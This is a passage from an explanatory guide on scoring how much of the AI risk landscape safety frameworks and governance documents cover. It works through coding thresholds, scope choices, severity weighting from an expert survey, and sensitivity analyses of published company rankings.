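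The analyst gets 100% coverage by leaving out seven categories, only one of which the framework mentions. Whether that is fair depends on the dispute over scope, which careful coding cannot settle.

These choices can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Framework F briefly mentions all 12 risks but commits the company to nothing, so it scores 1 on each.

| Headline figure | Framework E | Framework F |
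|---|---|---|
| Categories mentioned | 50% | 100% |
| Categories scoring at least 2 | 33% | 0% |
| Average score | 33% | 33% |

An analyst could rank either framework first, or call them equal, without changing a single score.

### Recalculating a published matrix

The same thing happens with real data. Covi Franklin's matrix in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, published in April 2026, has 609 cells (21 documents by 29 subcategories of risk). The scale again runs from 0 to 3, but the points have different meanings:

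- **0:** no mention.
- **1:** a mention in a preamble or statement of principles, with no provisions to act on it.
- **2:** specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices.
- **3:** specific provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body behind them.

The average score is 0.64 out of 3, or 21% of the maximum. Franklin also groups the subcategories into eight domains, which gives 168 cells, and reports how they are distributed:

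| Score | Share of domain-level cells | Share with at least this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not addressed | 58% | 100% |
| 1, mentioned only | 30% | 42% |
| 2, provisions | 10% | 12% |
| 3, provisions and enforcement | 2% | 2% |

The coverage figure is therefore 42%, 12% or 2%, depending on how "covered" is defined. Franklin emphasises the 12% figure, writing that nearly nine in ten cells contain either silence or language with no practical force. Someone who wanted to show that governments and companies had noticed the risks could use the same table to report that they address 42% of them.

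The 42% is probably a little low. The four shares imply an average of 0.56, but the eight domain averages Franklin publishes have a mean of 0.63. The gap fits the earlier suspicion that rounding turned some low domain scores into zeros.

Weighting the domains equally, on the other hand, hardly matters here. It gives 0.63, compared with 0.64 when all 29 subcategories count equally.

None of these figures describes safety frameworks alone, because the 21 documents also include laws and international declarations. The company frameworks have a much more uneven pattern:

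| Domain | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutional | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Human and societal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Anthropic's average is 1.3 over these five domains, 2.3 over the first two and 0.6 over the other three. Franklin argues that companies write the most about risks that overlap with their commercial interests, since safe deployment lets them keep growing, and the least about problems they contribute to, such as market concentration and job losses. The scores are consistent with both that explanation and the companies' own, which is that they wrote these documents for catastrophic risks and deal with other harms elsewhere.

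The definition of a 3 affects any comparison between companies and governments. Franklin reports that no company framework reached a 3 on any subcategory, because none had enforcement behind it. Anthropic's framework has higher average scores than the EU AI Act on alignment and control (2.3 to 1.3) and on security and conflict (2.3 to 0.5). But if only a 3 counts as coverage, the Act covers more than any company framework, since it contains many of the few provisions that scored a 3.

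A coder could also dispute how the rule applies to companies. California can now fine a developer for violating its own published framework, so some company commitments arguably carry penalties. A coder who accepts this argument would raise scores from 2 to 3, even though no company has changed its framework.

### Choosing weights

A plain share of categories weights them all equally. To weight them differently, the analyst uses the formula

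$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of category $i$ and $s_i$ is its score, from 0 for no coverage to 1 for full coverage.

The simplest alternative is to set weights by judgement. Stelling and colleagues do this for their 65 criteria, weighting each by how important they think it is for effective risk management. They publish the weights, so readers can see which ones they disagree with.

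This table shows how Framework E's headline figure changes when the analyst changes the weight of each category in the framework's two strongest domains (weapons and cyber misuse, and loss of control) relative to each category in the other two.

| Strong domains : other domains | Categories mentioned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 37% | 23% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 : 1 | 65% | 45% |
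| 3 : 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 1 : 0 | 100% | 73% |

The last row is the same as leaving the other domains out of scope. An analyst who excludes a risk gives it a weight of zero, which is a much stronger judgement than giving it a third of the weight of another.

### Weighting by expert estimates of severity

A third option is to weight each risk by its likely severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts led from MIT, is one possible source for these weights. It covers the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, so an analyst who codes frameworks against that list could use the results without mapping one taxonomy onto another.

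The survey used the Delphi method. In late 2025, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw the group's anonymous responses, and could revise their answers over two more rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses.

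These are the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

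Suppose a framework covers dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, but not the other three. With equal weights its coverage of these five risks is 2/5, or 40%. Weighting by average severity also gives 40%, because the averages are almost identical. Weighting by the probability of catastrophe gives

$$\frac{21.5 + 21.0}{21.5 + 16.6 + 21.0 + 18.0 + 12.8} = \frac{42.5}{89.9} \approx 47\%$$

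The two columns come from the same experts but weight harms differently. Average severity gives the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" no more weight than the step from "negligible" to "minor", even though the first could mean hundreds of thousands more deaths and the second a few more injuries. The probability of catastrophe counts only outcomes at the top level. The probabilities seem the better choice for safety frameworks, because the purpose of these frameworks is to prevent extreme harm.

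The survey's estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap. If every covered risk were at the bottom of its interval and every other risk at the top, the framework's coverage would be 33%, and the reverse would give 62%. Neither extreme is likely, but reporting the result as "47.3%" would suggest far more precision than the survey provides.

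The experts also considered a scenario in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimated probability of catastrophe falls from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, but only from 18.0% to 11% for power centralisation. Analysts measuring coverage should probably use the higher estimates, because the lower ones already assume some of the safeguards the analysts are looking for.

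Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. This matters less for weights than for forecasts, because if the experts had overestimated every probability by the same factor, the factor would cancel out and coverage would still be 47%. But experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the weights for different risks came from different groups. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. If one group was more pessimistic than another, its risk would get too much weight.

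The taxonomy causes two further problems. First, because the dangerous capabilities and weapons categories overlap, a framework with one good chapter on bioweapons could get credit in two of the most heavily weighted categories. Second, the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings for AI welfare as a judgement that it is unimportant, so an analyst should not use those ratings as weights.

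Asking experts a different question can also change the order of the risks. When all of them chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. A framework would get much more credit for addressing overreliance if the weights were based on these choices instead of on severity.

The survey's responsibility ratings also have some bearing on scope. Experts considered developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that the risks missing from its safety framework are someone else's responsibility, though it doesn't show that every risk belongs in one.

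An analyst should use equal weights for the main figure and report a severity-weighted figure beside it. If the two figures are close, the choice between these weightings has little effect on the result.

### The median and the peer ceiling

A study of several companies also needs a figure for the industry. Stelling and colleagues report two, both based on the same scores for twelve safety frameworks. The median company scored 18%. The "peer ceiling" is 51%, which is the score a company would get, under the study's usual weights, if it matched the highest score on every criterion.

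| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The median describes a typical framework, while the ceiling shows how much companies have already written into at least one framework. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Other companies could create such a role without a scientific breakthrough.

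The ceiling can be high even when every company scores low. If three companies each covered a different one of three risks, each would score 33% and the ceiling would be 100%. Adding companies to a study can raise the ceiling but never lower it, so an analyst can't compare the ceiling for twelve companies with the ceiling for five.

The 28% for risk analysis looks odd because OpenAI alone also scores 28% in that dimension. Both numbers can be right only if OpenAI has the top score, or very nearly, on almost every criterion. If the 28% is instead just the best company's total, the overall ceiling should be higher than 51%.

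### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic first at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The table lists Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores beside their results from AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

| Assessment | What it measures | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
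| SaferAI | Commitments in safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices more broadly | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | Six domains of safety practice | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks only | Four indicators taken from SaferAI | C− | C |

The Institute gave its evidence to seven independent experts, who graded companies in the domains they knew best and could weight each indicator as they saw fit. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains for an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

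Google DeepMind's lead over Meta comes mostly from grades in domains other than safety frameworks. It received a B− for information sharing and a C for current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmarks and user privacy, while Meta received a D+ and a D−. Their grades for safety frameworks were only one step apart. SaferAI and the Institute therefore both find the companies close together when they assess roughly the same thing, and the large gap appears only in the broader measures.

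Some of the difference between the two assessments could reflect changes to the frameworks. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, whereas the Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, after Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 of its framework.

Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. Each letter seems to cover a range of scores, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01 both earned a C from the Institute. OpenAI was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. A C and a C− for safety frameworks might therefore be 0.6 points apart or almost equal.

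Analysts also differ in how they score companies that have no framework. The Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for safety frameworks even though neither has published one, and said their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. A study that coded only frameworks would have to score both companies zero or leave them out.

Rankings can also change between rounds of the same assessment. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 round, but that Meta overtook it in the next. The article describes the two rounds as the same analysis, but between them SaferAI had switched to scoring only the companies' frameworks. Some of Meta's rise may therefore come from that switch, which removed the credit Google DeepMind had earned for its research and system cards.

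### How to run a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which results depend on the analyst's choices. It takes five steps:

1. **State the question.** "Which risks has the company noticed?" and "For which risks has it set thresholds?" need different bars, so a single range should not mix them.
2. **List the defensible choices.** The analyst does this before calculating any results. A choice is defensible if the analyst would accept it without knowing which company it helps.
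3. **Recalculate under each combination.** Changing one choice at a time can miss cases in which two choices reinforce each other. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with each coder's original scores.
4. **Report the range.** The main figure should be one that the analyst chose in advance, with the lowest and highest results beside it.
5. **Test each conclusion.** The analyst keeps the claims that hold in every version and qualifies or drops the rest.

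For Framework E, three possible bars, two levels of detail and two scopes make 12 combinations.

| Lowest score that counts | All 12 categories | All 4 domains | 5 categories in scope | 2 domains in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

Raising the threshold for "covered" from 1 to 3 lowers the headline figure by 48 percentage points on average. Narrowing the scope raises it by 37 points, and counting domains instead of categories raises it by 13. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on defining "covered" and justifying the scope.

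A range of 17% to 100% is too wide to be useful, which is why the first step matters. If the question is how much of the full list the company has promised to act on, the bar is 2 and the scope is all four domains. Only the level of detail is left to choose, and the analyst can report both figures, as in "33% of categories, or 50% of domains".

In all 12 versions, Framework E covers weapons and cyber misuse at least as well as any other domain and gets no credit for present harms. The claim that it covers more than half of the risks fails in seven of the 12.

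The same test works on SaferAI's published results. Stelling and colleagues give their four dimensions equal weight, but another analyst might reasonably count one of them double. These are the totals for the top five companies, recalculated from the published dimension scores:

| Weighting | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 34.3 | 33.3 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
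| Identification doubled | 32.6 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 20.6 |
| Analysis doubled | 31.6 | 32.2 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Treatment doubled | 35.6 | 34.2 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Governance doubled | 37.2 | 33.6 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic in two of the five versions, and Google DeepMind overtakes Meta in one. Google DeepMind also drops behind Microsoft and Amazon to seventh place when the weight on governance is doubled. The published dimension scores are rounded to whole percentages, so gaps of less than a point in this table may not be real. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore best treated as roughly tied for first place, and the order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on the weights.

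Other results are much more stable. G42 comes third and Cohere last in all five versions. OpenAI scores higher than both Meta and Google DeepMind in all four dimensions, so no choice of weights could put either company ahead of OpenAI. Checking whether one company outscores another in every dimension is a quick way to find rankings that don't depend on the weights.

Readers can run these tests themselves if the analyst publishes the scores in a usable form. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored companies' AI safety policies against 42 recommended practices and published an open spreadsheet where readers can enter different scores and see how the company totals change. Readers can also reweight the Future of Life Institute's six domains, but they can't test the choices made within a domain, because the Institute keeps each expert's grades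 confidential and the experts set their own weights.
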